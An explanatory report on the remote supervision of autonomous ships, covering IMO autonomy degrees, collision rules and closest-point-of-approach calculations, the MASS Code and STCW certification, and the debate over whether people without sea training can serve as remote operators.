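# Remote operation of autonomous ships: can people without maritime training supervise collision avoidance?

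## How a ship is supervised from shore and how collisions are avoided

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that makes the rules for international shipping, calls an autonomous ship a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. At the start of a review of its treaties, IMO (2018) defined a MASS as a ship which, "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human ...". This definition covers both a survey vessel with nobody aboard and a harbour ferry that docks itself while a crew member stands by the controls.

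Shipowners want autonomous ships partly to save money and partly because officers are scarce. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, cites a 2021 industry forecast of a shortfall of about 89,000 officers by 2026. Norwegian developers want to address this by moving the bridge crew ashore and having one crew supervise several ships.

A remote operator still watches an autonomous ship from a remote operations centre (called a "shore control centre" in older papers) and takes control when the software cannot handle a situation. On an ordinary ship, the same responsibility falls to a navigator with a deck officer's certificate, which requires a year or more at sea and a long syllabus. People disagree about whether the remote operator needs this certificate too. Some hold that only trained seafarers should do the work, others that people who have never worked at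 sea can learn it, and others want a separate qualification for the remote role.

### Steering from a distance and supervising

IMO's *Autonomous shipping* sorts ships into four degrees of autonomy:

| Degree | Seafarers aboard | Who or what controls the ship |
|---|---|---|
| One | Yes, ready to take control | The seafarers, with automated processes and decision support |
| Two | Yes, available to take control | People at another location |
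| Three | None | People at another location |
| Four | Not specified | The ship's operating system, which makes decisions and determines actions by itself |

People often read too much into the IMO's degrees of autonomy. Crossley (2026) wrote *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* for a marine insurer whose members had started being asked on forms for their ships' "degree of autonomy". He points out that the IMO devised the degrees to test how its conventions would apply, not to classify ships in service. Read by itself, degree one seems to fit almost any modern ship with an integrated bridge and a set of alarms. Crossley advises answering "Not applicable" for a ship that has a full crew and neither remote control nor autonomous navigation.

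The scale is also of limited use for describing the shore operator's work, because it defines degrees two and three by where the people are and degree four by what makes the decisions. A ship that finds its own way around traffic while someone ashore watches and can step in has features of both degrees three and four. The operator's work depends more on whether they steer the ship or supervise it than on the ship's degree.

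An operator who steers a ship remotely sets its course and speed over a data link and controls it continuously. An operator who supervises watches an autonomous navigation system, which detects other vessels, assesses the risk of collision, then chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out unless the operator stops it. A decision support system only warns or proposes, and nothing happens until a person acts. Under the IMO's MASS Code, adopted in May 2026, both onboard and remote crew should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify the decisions it initiates, and intervene or override it, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026). A supervisor may go a whole watch without touching the controls and then have to steer at short notice, in a situation that developed while the software was in control.

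### Inside a remote operations centre

Collision avoidance is only part of the work of a shore centre. *CMOROC / Project Summary* (2023), from the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), divides the staff into a fleet supervisor, remote navigators, remote engineers and a system administrator, who handle direct control, monitoring, emergencies and planning.

Krogness describes how the screens would work in SEAMLESS, a research project on autonomous shipping. In normal running, the shore crew sees only the most critical information from each ship, so it can watch several at once. When a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships need help at once, another crew takes over responsibility. Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, reports a similar arrangement already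 in use in the Middle East, where a small team ashore oversees several uncrewed surveillance vessels and intervenes when required. Haagensen is an executive of Ocean Infinity, the company that runs the vessels, and so has an interest in favouring the model. He still calls it the more demanding way of working, because the people ashore must make decisions from integrated data, whereas a crew on board could look out of the window.

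In Stockholm, Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, improvised a remote operations centre on the bridge of a small automated ferry by covering its windows. One operator worked with four camera feeds, a chart overlaid with lidar (laser ranging) data, and the thruster controls. The team then staged a person overboard, a battery fire with evacuation, and a loss of control that set the ferry drifting. The operator found the room calmer than the bridge during ordinary safety drills, and thought this could help clear thinking. He also warned that the work could come to feel "a little like a video game" if the cues were weak. At the busiest moments he was handling the ferry, the radio, the rescue services and the passengers at once, which he called "too many external links". He asked for a bird's-eye view that would automatically detect people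 and objects in the water. The exercise involved one operator on one calm autumn day, so it shows what the work consists of better than how well people do it.

### The rules for avoiding collisions

A ship must comply with the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) whether a person or an autonomous system steers it. A supervisor needs to know a few of these rules well.

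Rule 5 requires a proper look-out at all times, by sight, hearing and every other available means. An operator ashore does this through cameras, microphones, radar and the automatic identification system (AIS). AIS broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio, but many small craft do not carry it.

Rule 7 covers the risk of collision. The oldest test, which requires only a compass, is to check whether the bearing of an approaching ship changes. If it does not change appreciably, the two ships are on course to collide. With a very large ship, or at close range, there can be a risk even when the bearing does change. If there is any doubt, the navigator must assume the risk exists.

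What each ship must do depends on how they meet. A ship is overtaking if it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind that ship's beam (the line straight out from its side), and it must keep clear until it is well past. Two power-driven ships that meet head-on must each turn to starboard (right) so that they pass port side to port side. When two power-driven ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and should avoid passing ahead of it if circumstances allow.

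The ship that must keep clear is called the give-way vessel, and it must act early and substantially. The other ship, the stand-on vessel, must hold its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can plan around it. The stand-on vessel may act once the give-way vessel is plainly failing to keep clear, and it must act when the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. Software that holds a steady course towards another ship may therefore be doing what the rules require, and a supervisor who does not know the stand-on duty could intervene and make a safe passing unsafe.

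These rules have exceptions. A power-driven ship gives way to a vessel engaged in fishing, a sailing vessel or one that cannot manoeuvre properly, unless the other vessel is overtaking it. In fog, when ships cannot see each other, neither is the give-way or stand-on vessel, and each must take care to avoid the other.

The COLREGs give hardly any figures for time or distance. A manoeuvre must be made "in ample time" and leave a "safe distance", and under Rule 2 neglect is judged against the ordinary practice of seamen. Navigators have to judge how many miles are safe in a given fjord on a given night, and they learn to do this largely on watch.

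### The closest point of approach

Software and navigators alike put numbers on the risk by means of the closest point of approach, the moment at which two ships will be nearest each other if neither changes course or speed. The time until then is the TCPA and the distance at that moment is the DCPA. Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to one's own ship and **v** its relative velocity, meaning its velocity minus one's own. After a time t the other ship's relative position is **r** + **v**t. The length of that vector is smallest when it stands at right angles to **v**, that is, when **v**·(**r** + **v**t) = 0. Solving for t gives

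TCPA = −(**r**·**v**) / |**v**|²

DCPA = |**r** + **v** · TCPA|

A negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their closest point of approach. If **v** is zero, the distance between them stays constant and TCPA is undefined.

### One encounter, from detection to intervention

A ship is going north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour) in open water and good visibility. Its sensors pick up another power-driven ship 3 nautical miles to the north and 3 to the east, going west at 12 knots. With east as the first coordinate and north as the second, the other ship's relative position is **r** = (3, 3). Its velocity is (−12, 0) and own ship's is (0, 12), so its relative velocity is **v** = (−12, −12). Then **r**·**v** = −72 and |**v**|² = 288. The time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is 72/288 of an hour, or 15 minutes, and the distance at that point (DCPA) is zero. If neither ship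 changes course or speed, they will collide. Until then, the other ship stays at the same bearing, 45 degrees off the starboard bow.

The autonomous navigation system classifies this as a crossing. The other ship is to starboard, so own ship must give way, preferably by passing behind it. The system proposes an immediate 30-degree turn to starboard. That changes own ship's velocity to about (6, 10.4) and the relative velocity to (−18, −10.4), and the same two formulas now give a closest distance of about 1.1 miles after about 12 minutes. The table compares this turn with some alternatives, ignoring the time a ship takes to turn or slow down.

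| Own ship's action | Closest distance (nautical miles) | Minutes after detection | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds course and speed | 0 | 15 | Collision |
| Turns 30° to starboard at once | 1.1 | 12 | Behind the other ship |
| Turns 60° to starboard at once | 2.1 | 9.5 | Behind |
| Slows to 6 knots at once | 1.3 | 18 | Behind |
| Turns 30° to port at once | 1.1 | 20.5 | Ahead |
| Turns 30° to starboard after ten minutes | 0.4 | 14 | Behind |

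The turn to port takes own ship across the other ship's bow, although it leaves the same closest distance, 1.1 miles, as the turn to starboard. If the other ship's officer grows worried and acts, the likely response is a turn to starboard, towards the ship crossing ahead, because the rules discourage a turn to port for a vessel on the port side. An operator who looks only at the closest distance will miss this danger, since seeing it requires knowing the rules. Delay also reduces the distance that a given turn will gain. While both ships hold their course, that distance is proportional to the time left, so a turn made with five minutes remaining gains a third as much as one made with fifteen.

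The system now draws its new track on the operator's chart, sounds an alert and shows when the turn will begin. The operator, who may have been looking at another ship, has to build up situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the ship, understanding it and predicting what happens next. In this case, the operator must find the other vessel on the radar and the camera, recognise that the supervised ship must give way, and work out where a starboard turn leads and whether there is shallow water or a third vessel on that side. If the planned turn fits what they find, the operator should leave the controls alone and keep watching until the other ship is past and clear.

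Now suppose the camera shows a small sailing boat without AIS where the turn would lead, and the software has missed it. The operator cancels the turn and slows the ship down. This is a takeover, in which the operator detects a problem and takes control unprompted. In a handover, the system detects the problem, such as a failed radar or traffic through which it can find no acceptable track, and prompts the operator to take control. A handover request can alert an operator whose attention is elsewhere, but a takeover depends on the operator noticing the problem, because no alarm will sound for an object the software has failed to detect.

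### What a deck officer has learned

The International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW) sets the minimum qualifications for navigators. To take charge of a navigational watch on a ship of 500 gross tonnage or more (a measure of a ship's internal volume), a candidate must be at least 18 and complete an approved course of education. The candidate also needs 12 months of sea service within a training programme that includes documented training on board, or 36 months without such a programme. At least six months of the sea time must include bridge watchkeeping under an officer's supervision. A master of a large ship normally needs three years as a watchkeeping officer, or two if one of them was as chief mate.

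The syllabus includes a thorough knowledge of the COLREGs, radar with automatic plotting of other ships' tracks, electronic charts, fixing position by landmarks and stars, passage planning, ship handling, and teamwork on the bridge. It also covers cargo, stability, pollution prevention, radio, firefighting, first aid and survival craft. Much of this second group looks irrelevant to someone who watches traffic from a desk, but the Stockholm exercise suggests that some of it may matter. Firefighters there told Costa and colleagues that in complex rescues they depend on directions from the crew, whom they expect to know everything about the vessel.

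A person without sea training is someone with no seafaring certificate and no professional experience at sea. This could be an office worker who has had a short briefing on the COLREGs, a keen weekend sailor or a regular player of video games. Because these people know different things, a result obtained with one of them may not hold for the others.

### What sails today

There are few autonomous ships, and those that carry cargo or passengers still tend to have someone aboard. Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel that maps and inspects the seabed, sails with nobody aboard and is operated from shore. Krogness puts the saving in crew at 75 per cent, so a good part of the work has moved ashore rather than disappeared. Marit, an all-electric cargo vessel built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, was awaiting final approval in July 2026 and had two people aboard who could take control if necessary.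 SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* (2026) reports that the SEAMLESS project demonstrated an autonomous voyage in June 2026, with remote operators monitoring it.

The ferry in the Stockholm exercise was MF Estelle, which carries up to 24 passengers over a 700-metre route in the inner city. Normally one operator is aboard to start the crossing. The ferry then raises its ramp, crosses and docks automatically, with manual control available throughout. Estelle has no dedicated remote operations centre, so Costa and colleagues had to improvise one. Estelle is similar to milliAmpere2, a Norwegian research ferry used in simulator studies of remote operators.

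A much larger test should come at Lavik–Oppedal, a 5.6-kilometre crossing of the Sognefjord on Norway's west coast. Ferry Shipping News' *Fjord1 and the Norwegian Public Roads Administration have signed a contract* (2024) reports that the contract lists 23 functions to be automated from 2027 and requires a control centre on land. In March 2026, Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* still gave that autumn as the expected start for ferries with minimal human intervention on the route.

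The autonomous service did not start then, and the supplier had never planned for it to. HAV Group (2024), whose subsidiary is building the navigation system, scheduled four new ferries for 1 September 2026, automatic crossing and docking for 2027, and autonomous navigation for 2028. The ferries missed the first date, and Shippax's *Fjord1 to begin operations on busy E39 corridor* (2026) reported on 28 August that they were late from their Turkish yard. Fjord1 expected delivery during the autumn and planned to introduce them one at a time after testing. For the first months of the contract, it would run the crossing with four older ferries, two of them from the previous operator.

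## The view that only trained seafarers should supervise, and how far the law adopts it

### The argument from seamanship

People who want only trained seafarers in the remote operations centre base their case on the wording of the COLREGs, which leaves "ample time" and "safe distance" to the navigator's judgement. In the crossing worked through earlier, a 30-degree turn kept the two ships 1.1 nautical miles apart. Two small cargo ships could pass comfortably at that distance on a calm day. In a heavy sea, or if the other ship were towing a barge, an officer might want twice as much, and a harbour approach would not have room for that. No checklist covers every such case, so on this view whoever allows the software's turn must be able to judge it as a watchkeeping officer would.

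In *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, an opinion article of November 2026, Tsipursky argues that a reassuring summary from an AI look-out aid does not relieve bridge officers of their duty under Rule 5 to appraise the situation. He proposes a drill in which the instructor presents such a summary alongside a conflicting observation from another source. The trainee has to identify the claims in the summary, which observations would confirm or contradict them, what remains unknown, and when to call the master. An operator ashore relies on such summaries even more, because they have no direct view from the ship.

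One reply is that programmers have already had to turn "ample time" into numbers, so the supervisor only checks the software's decision. An instructor can also teach a drill like Tsipursky's ashore. Both points hold for ordinary encounters, but whoever checks the software's numbers still needs some idea of what they should be.

The case for seafarers is stronger when the software fails. The supervisor of an autonomous navigation system has to handle the situations it cannot resolve, which are likely to be harder than the average encounter. In *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience*, Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones restate an old "irony of automation": people will have to take over when the technology fails, however advanced it is. An operator who knows the traffic only from what the software shows then has little else to rely on.

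They cite the collision of the destroyer USS John S McCain with the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait, which killed several of the destroyer's sailors. Her crew believed they had lost steering, mishandled the controls during a transfer of control, and veered off course. The accident is good evidence that a change of control is dangerous, but the crew were trained sailors, so it is weak support for the claim that sea training makes such a change safe.

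Designers can reply that a ship in trouble does not always need someone to navigate it out. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* recommends a predefined "fallback state" for a ship that can no longer stay within its approved operating limits. A slow ferry on a short crossing, for example, could stop and hold position. But a fallback state does not help with a failure that the system has not recognised, such as the sailing boat missing from its picture, and a ship that stops in a busy lane becomes a hazard to others.

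Experience matters to this argument because the collision formulas assume that both ships hold their course and speed, and real ships often don't. An officer who has stood watches knows that a loaded tanker turns slowly, that a trawler may change course without warning, and that the skipper of a hired yacht may not know the rules. One Norwegian officer, quoted by Norwegian SciTech News, did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres if it ignored the "bad weather route" that other ships take. That route is a local custom that a newcomer could easily miss.

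In February 2026, IMO member states debated whether simulator training could replace part of the sea service that a new officer needs. According to IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee*, some stressed the "unique value" of learning at sea for professional judgement. Others replied that trainees can encounter more ship types, conditions and emergencies in a simulator than they are likely to on a voyage. India thought a change would be premature without robust evidence.

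The Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review* (2026) reports that more than 37 flag states (the states in which ships are registered) support the provisional outcome, which would let simulator training replace up to three months of sea service. A candidate on the twelve-month route would still spend at least nine months at sea. Governments are prepared to treat sea experience as partly replaceable, although no one has yet shown that the two kinds of training are equivalent.

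Experience can also mislead. Palbar Misas and colleagues describe a 2015 collision on the River Humber between a car carrier and a ferry. A pilot, whose job is to know the local waters, misread the ship's motion because of an optical illusion and the design of the bridge, and took the wrong action. Palbar Misas and colleagues warn that remote operators could become similarly disoriented when the instruments disagree with what they see. Experience on a real bridge may not prepare operators for this.

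Finally, emergencies involve much more than collision avoidance, as the Stockholm exercise showed, and remote operation adds further dangers. Palbar Misas and colleagues cite MOSES, a European project on autonomous ships, which attributed 43 per cent of the causal factors in its loss scenarios to cyberattacks or connectivity problems. An attacker can feed a ship false satellite positions or false AIS tracks. A deck officer has learned to fix a position by radar and landmarks, and can use this to detect false satellite positions, provided the radar and camera data still reach the shore.

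The main reply is that a centre employs a team. If an operator can call on a former captain, an engineer and a security specialist in an emergency, someone in the room needs sea training, but not every operator does. Whether a captain at the next desk can help in time depends on how fast the emergency develops. Most seafarers also have not learned to deal with a cyberattack on a ship with nobody aboard to check the equipment, and Palbar Misas and colleagues want to extend mariners' existing training for this reason.

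Some advocates of AI in shipping also insist on skilled mariners. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* quotes Torsten Pedersen, who runs ship management for the container line CMA CGM's own fleet and earlier took an AI look-out system from trials to 100 ships at another company. He thinks the system helps able and motivated officers but cannot make up for poor ones. Yarden Gross, chief executive of the company that makes it, says it will not replace seafarers, though he has a commercial reason to reassure the officers who will use it. Both men are discussing an aid for officers on a crewed bridge, who are already seafarers, so their opinions add little to the question of who should supervise from shore.

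### What 1,009 Norwegian officers wrote

The largest body of testimony for this view comes from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships, who answered open-ended questions about the safety of automation and autonomy. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) analysed the answers with a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, and found twelve topics. In Norwegian SciTech News, NTNU presents these topics as reasons for low confidence in autonomous ships and calls the study the largest of its kind in the world.

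Four of the twelve are about keeping people in charge. The officers wanted human control of automation in general, a manual override, a continued human presence, and enough crew on board. Three concern the technology: whether the automation is reliable, has backup systems, and can cope with different weather and traffic. Three more concern what could be lost as machines take over: important tasks such as maintenance and evacuation, the handling of crises such as a total power failure, and seafarers' competence and alertness. The last two are about how companies introduce the systems. The officers asked for user-friendly systems with proper training for operators, and for a gradual, controlled introduction with people on board.

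These officers have a stake in the answer, because smaller crews mean fewer jobs at sea and an officer's certificate loses value if people without one can do the work. Aalberg compares them with doctors, who tend to believe they judge complicated cases better than AI does, although research often finds the best results when people and systems work together.

Self-interest doesn't explain everything the officers wrote. Aalberg was surprised how many worried most about losing their own skills. One wrote, "Crews are becoming lazy because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything." Aalberg compares this with drivers who are used to satellite navigation and automatic gears and would struggle to go back to a map and a gear stick. He expects the captain of a ferry that always sails itself to lose the intuition needed for bad weather and critical events.

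If skill fades when software does the work, a captain who moves ashore will also lose some of it, which complicates the argument from seamanship. A certificate earned ten years earlier will not show how much skill is left, and an employer who hires only former captains would still need to keep them in practice.

The survey is good evidence of what worries experienced officers. It cannot show that they would supervise an autonomous ship better than other people, because nobody tested them. None of its twelve topics is a requirement that operators ashore hold a deck officer's certificate. The officers mostly asked for people on board, and a remote operations centre would not meet that demand even if all its operators were retired captains.

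### The MASS Code: master and override

The MASS Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory code for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). It applies to ships covered by the first chapter of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), generally those on international voyages. It therefore does not cover passenger ferries such as MF Estelle, or a cargo vessel that only crosses the Oslofjord. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. Even for a large cargo ship, the Code is used only where the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

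IMO is firmest about the master. It recommends that a human master be responsible for every MASS in every mode of operation, with the means to intervene. The master may be ashore, but if anybody is on board, the master should be too. A shipowner who sends two technicians on a voyage would thus have to send the master with them, which reduces the saving in crew. Different masters may command the ship during a voyage, one at a time, and each should have enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The software should not be able to use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval.

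Under the Code, remote operators who manage a ship's operations should always be "able and prepared" to take over from its autonomous functions. This is the closest the Code comes to the argument from seamanship, because a person who cannot navigate can hardly take over navigation. The override should be simple to operate, independent of the system it controls, and immediate in effect. IMO also recommends giving the operator "ample time" and enough information to build situation awareness and take control, but, like the COLREGs, it does not put a figure on "ample time".

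### The certificate of the person ashore

The law on certificates is less settled. STCW applies to seafarers serving on board ships. MarineLink reported ahead of an IMO working group's April 2024 meeting that the group had concluded the convention does not apply to masters and operators in a remote operations centre. The MASS Code would have to deal with their training, using STCW as a basis.

At the start of its chapter on manning and training, IMO's finished Code leaves the choice to the flag state, which "may" consider the STCW standards for roles in the centre. But later in the same chapter, the Code recommends that all remote operators, whatever their rank, have qualifications at "a level not less than" the STCW standard. It also recommends further training in remote operations and in the particular ship and centre. The table separates what binds states now from what IMO recommends and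 what it leaves open.

| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Must the ship follow the COLREGs? | Yes | Required by treaty |
| Must officers on board hold STCW certificates? | Yes | Required by treaty |
| Must an operator ashore hold an STCW certificate? | STCW covers only people serving on board | No requirement in STCW |
| Should an operator ashore be qualified to at least STCW level? | Yes, with extra training for remote work | Recommended |
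| Should the operator be able to override the navigation system? | Yes, immediately | Recommended |
| Does the centre count as part of the bridge, so that STCW watchkeeping rules apply there? | The flag state may treat it so | Left to the flag state |
| Does work in the centre count as sea service when an operator renews a certificate? | The flag state may accept it | Left to the flag state |

A "level not less than" STCW can also be read in more than one way. On a strict reading, the level includes sea service, so only a person who has been to sea can reach it. On a looser reading, it means the knowledge and skills in the STCW tables, which somebody could in principle acquire and demonstrate ashore. STCW also has a lower grade for ratings, who assist the officer on a navigational watch. IMO ties the operator's competence to "the capacity to be filled" without stating which grade suits a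 person who only monitors. A flag state that wanted to employ people without sea training could rely on the looser reading or argue that the lower grade is enough, although the strict reading seems closer to the ordinary sense of the words.

The Code's preamble requires the use of MASS to conform to the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 94 of the convention obliges a flag state to ensure that each ship is in the charge of a master and officers with appropriate qualifications, in particular in seamanship and navigation. The article doesn't specify a certificate or a place of work. A state would find it hard to meet this obligation if it put somebody with no knowledge of seamanship in charge of a ship, but it could more easily defend a supervisor without sea training who worked under a qualified master.

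The IMO chose the optional wording deliberately. Its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* records that the link between remote operators and STCW was still unsettled when the delegates met. One delegation thought there was too little experience of remote operation centres to decide whether one could count as part of the bridge. The committee sent the question to a working group, which reaffirmed the optional text. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* also highlighted the wording, describing it as a decision "for the present".

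If a flag state accepts remote work as sea service for renewing a certificate, a captain could move ashore, renew every few years and never go back to sea. A centre staffed this way would still have a certified seafarer at every desk, but they would lack the recent experience that the argument from seamanship relies on. IMO does not allow this for a first certificate, so a person who has never been to sea cannot use remote work to qualify for one.

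### When the rules may become binding

Until a mandatory code is in force, each flag state decides how much of this to adopt. IMO aims to adopt a mandatory version in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group admitted that the date was ambitious but kept the target for adoption. An experience-building phase will come first, in which states report how the voluntary code works in practice. The committee postponed the framework for this phase to its December 2026 session because the working group had run out of time. Work on the mandatory text should continue in 2028 and may add a new chapter to SOLAS, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

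Training rules will come in three steps: general provisions in the voluntary code, guidance during the experience-building phase, and later, mandatory standards in "an appropriate IMO instrument", which the committee did not name. STCW is an obvious candidate, and IMO is already revising it, having begun with the chapters on deck and engine officers. According to IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code*, there are more than 400 gaps to address, and the safety committee is expected to consider the revised treaty for approval in 2029 or 2030. The date of adoption is still open.

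Meanwhile, states have some room to experiment. DNV's *IMO Sub-committee on human element, training and watchkeeping (HTW11)* reports that the existing STCW regulation on trials also applies to trials of autonomous ships. Evidence from such trials could still influence the mandatory standards, so the studies of people without sea training may matter more in the next few years than after 2030.

The negotiations also concern jobs. The Cook Islands delegation asked IMO how it would ensure a fair transition for the many seafarers, especially from developing countries, who may need other work. States had agreed earlier that labour and social questions about remote operators belong to the International Labour Organization, according to a British-led paper held by the Council of the EU. Reserving shore posts for certified seafarers would protect some seafarers' jobs, so some governments have a reason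 to support such a rule regardless of the simulator results.

### The British pilot scheme

The United Kingdom has been more specific than IMO. Its Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) issued a training and certification scheme for remote operators in June 2025, which MCA (2025) describes as a pilot framework. Under MCA's *RO Certification Framework*, a remote operator at management level must hold a valid certificate by one of three routes:

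- the certificate and training set out in the Workboat Code, the British safety code for small commercial vessels, for the area of operation;
- a management-level STCW certificate;
- a senior deck officer's certificate for fishing vessels, together with a conversion to an STCW master's qualification for small ships.

A person with no maritime certificate therefore may not operate the controls at this level, however well they do in a simulator. MCA's *RO Role Descriptor* likewise assumes that remote operators in general already hold an STCW certificate, or another certificate of competence that the agency accepts for commercial work, and have the corresponding experience.

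The British rule is stricter than IMO's in that it names the certificates, but it is more relaxed about which ones count. The skipper of a small workboat can qualify without having served as an officer on a large merchant ship. This suits the small uncrewed craft that the Workboat Code covers, but it also shows that the phrase "trained seafarer" is vague. A workboat skipper who knows an estuary well may not know how to bring a container ship through the Singapore Strait. If the argument from seamanship is right about local experience, a certificate for one kind of ship is weaker evidence that its holder can supervise another kind.

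The MCA's guidance note *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators* repeats the Workboat Code's definition of a remote operator as any person with "recognised or certifiable experience" who is engaged in remote operation. Recognised experience need not mean a certificate, so the definition could include some people without one. The note also describes national standards as still under development, so the list of certificates in the pilot framework may change.

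The role descriptor allows operators to call on engineers, technicians and other specialists during a watch, which largely fits the reply about teamwork. But the agency presents these specialists as help for a certified operator, not as a replacement.

The British scheme was also written for operators who steer the vessels remotely. The agency has not yet said whether someone who only watches an autonomous navigation system, with a certified master in the same room, would need the same certificate.

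## The view that people who have never worked at sea can do the job

People who think remote operators need no sea training argue that supervising a ship through screens is a different job from keeping watch on its bridge.

People who hold this view may be claiming only that someone without sea training can watch a slow ferry on a fixed route, such as MF Estelle's 700-metre crossing in Stockholm. Or they may be making the stronger claim that such a person can supervise a cargo ship among tankers, trawlers and yachts. Evidence for the first claim gives little support to the second, because an operator can get to know one short crossing very well, whereas a cargo ship keeps entering new waters and meeting new traffic.

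Some researchers openly defend the aviation counterpart of the strong claim. In *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions*, Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017) had people supervise a simulated cargo drone and concluded that people without pilot training could do the job. In *Sailing with a Ghost Ship*, a master's thesis advised by Rolls-Royce Marine, Jung (2017) likened supervising a cargo ship to playing a video game, because in both a person controls something through an interface without touching it. Jung interviewed gamers for design ideas but tested the prototype with sailors and an expert on autonomous ships. The simulator studies of the research ferry milliAmpere2 are relevant mainly to the weak claim.

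Many people who want the work moved ashore hold neither claim. Håvard Nordahl, the SINTEF researcher whom Krogness quotes, expects seafarers to do it.

### Screens instead of a bridge

An officer on the bridge feels the ship roll, hears the engines change and looks out of the window. An operator ashore gets this information only through sensors, so the skill of reading it firsthand has little use there. Research on drones supports this view. *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)* (Pagan, Astwood and Phillips, 2014) cites interviews showing that several of a fighter pilot's skills go unused with a drone, such as judging the aircraft's performance by feel and using peripheral vision to land. In Defense One's *New mission simulator tests potential drone operators based on personality info* (2017), Phillip Mangos said that remote flying takes "a completely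 different set of skills". His company was developing a test for selecting drone operators, so he had a commercial reason to think so.

Pagan and colleagues, who work for the US Navy, then compared two job analyses, both with Mangos as first author. Drone operators had rated 42 attributes as important for their work, and 38 of these were also on the list for student naval pilots. This overlap is weak evidence for hiring pilots, because most of the shared attributes are very general. The top three for drone operators were dependability, understanding speech and accountability, which a good ambulance dispatcher also has. Mangos and colleagues also deliberately left knowledge off the pilots' list, because trainees acquire it on the course. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a ship's supervisor needs a navigator's knowledge of rules and traffic, which is the main point in dispute.

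Gamers may bring relevant skills, because they are used to simulated worlds, joysticks and several displays. Feltman (2014), in *Effects Of Video Game Playing And Training On Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Performance*, tested 92 students on a computer task that imitates parts of a pilot's work. They had to simultaneously keep two tanks near a set level, track a target with a joystick and respond to system failures. Gamers did better than non-gamers on many of the measures. Students given an extra 20 minutes of training also did better than those without it, so employers may be able to teach some of these skills.

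Games may have built these skills, or people who already had them may have taken up gaming. An employer who recruits gamers doesn't need to know which. The more serious objection is that games keep players busy, while a supervisor may sit through hours when nothing happens. Feltman cites research linking boredom to slower reactions and more errors, but her test lasted only ten minutes, too short to show how gamers would cope with a quiet night watch.

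### Recognising trouble and stopping

The software already applies the COLREGs, so on this view the operator only has to recognise trouble and choose a safe action, such as stopping.

The crossing described earlier, in which two ships at 12 knots would collide after 15 minutes, shows when this works. Suppose the supervised ship needs one nautical mile to stop and slows at a constant rate. If the operator stops it as soon as the sensors detect the other ship, the two will pass 2 miles apart. That is a wider gap than the software's 30-degree turn would leave, and the operator doesn't need to know which ship must give way. If the operator waits until five minutes before the collision, the ships will pass only about 0.2 miles apart. A vessel that could stop almost at once would still leave a gap of a mile.

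The view is easier to defend for small, slow ferries than for cargo ships. Such a ferry can stop quickly, and a needless stop usually delays its passengers by a few minutes, so the operator can stop it whenever in doubt. The operator of a cargo ship has to decide much earlier, when there may be little sign of trouble.

Stopping can also be wrong, because a stand-on vessel that stops may stay in the path of a ship that was turning to pass behind it. An operator who knows only how to press the stop button cannot tell when stopping is wrong, although an interface that explains the rules might help.

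Recognising trouble is probably harder than deciding how to respond. To spot a sailing boat that the software has missed, the operator needs some idea of what the traffic should look like. A newcomer could learn this for one short crossing by watching the same water for a few weeks. It is much less clear how they would learn it for a ship that sails from the Baltic to Singapore.

### Skills that fade ashore

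If skills fade, as the Norwegian officers feared, a former captain would also lose some of the advantage over a well-trained newcomer. Skills may start to fade before the captain moves ashore. Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, interviewed five navigators on two Norwegian ferries that cross automatically, one of which also docks by itself. All five held the highest Norwegian deck licence, yet they described their role as "backup" for the automation.

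Veitch and colleagues cite the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 as an example of what can happen when skills fade. The automatic system handed control to the crew after detecting faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled over the Atlantic. Investigators listed a lack of training in manual handling at high altitude among the contributing causes. Aviation guidelines now recommend that pilots regularly practise flying by hand.

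However, a captain's skills will not all fade at the same rate. A captain who supervises traffic every day keeps applying the COLREGs and judging what other ships will do, but gets no practice at handling a heavy ship in a gale. If supervising collision avoidance depends on the traffic skills, the captain's most useful advantage over newcomers may last longest. Newcomers will also forget things, because they won't use what they learned about emergencies in a simulator during the same quiet watches.

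Regular simulator practice would help both captains and people who have never worked at sea. An employer who relies on it to maintain captains' skills has accepted that a simulator can teach some of the job, though refreshing an old skill is usually easier than learning a new one.

### The officer shortage

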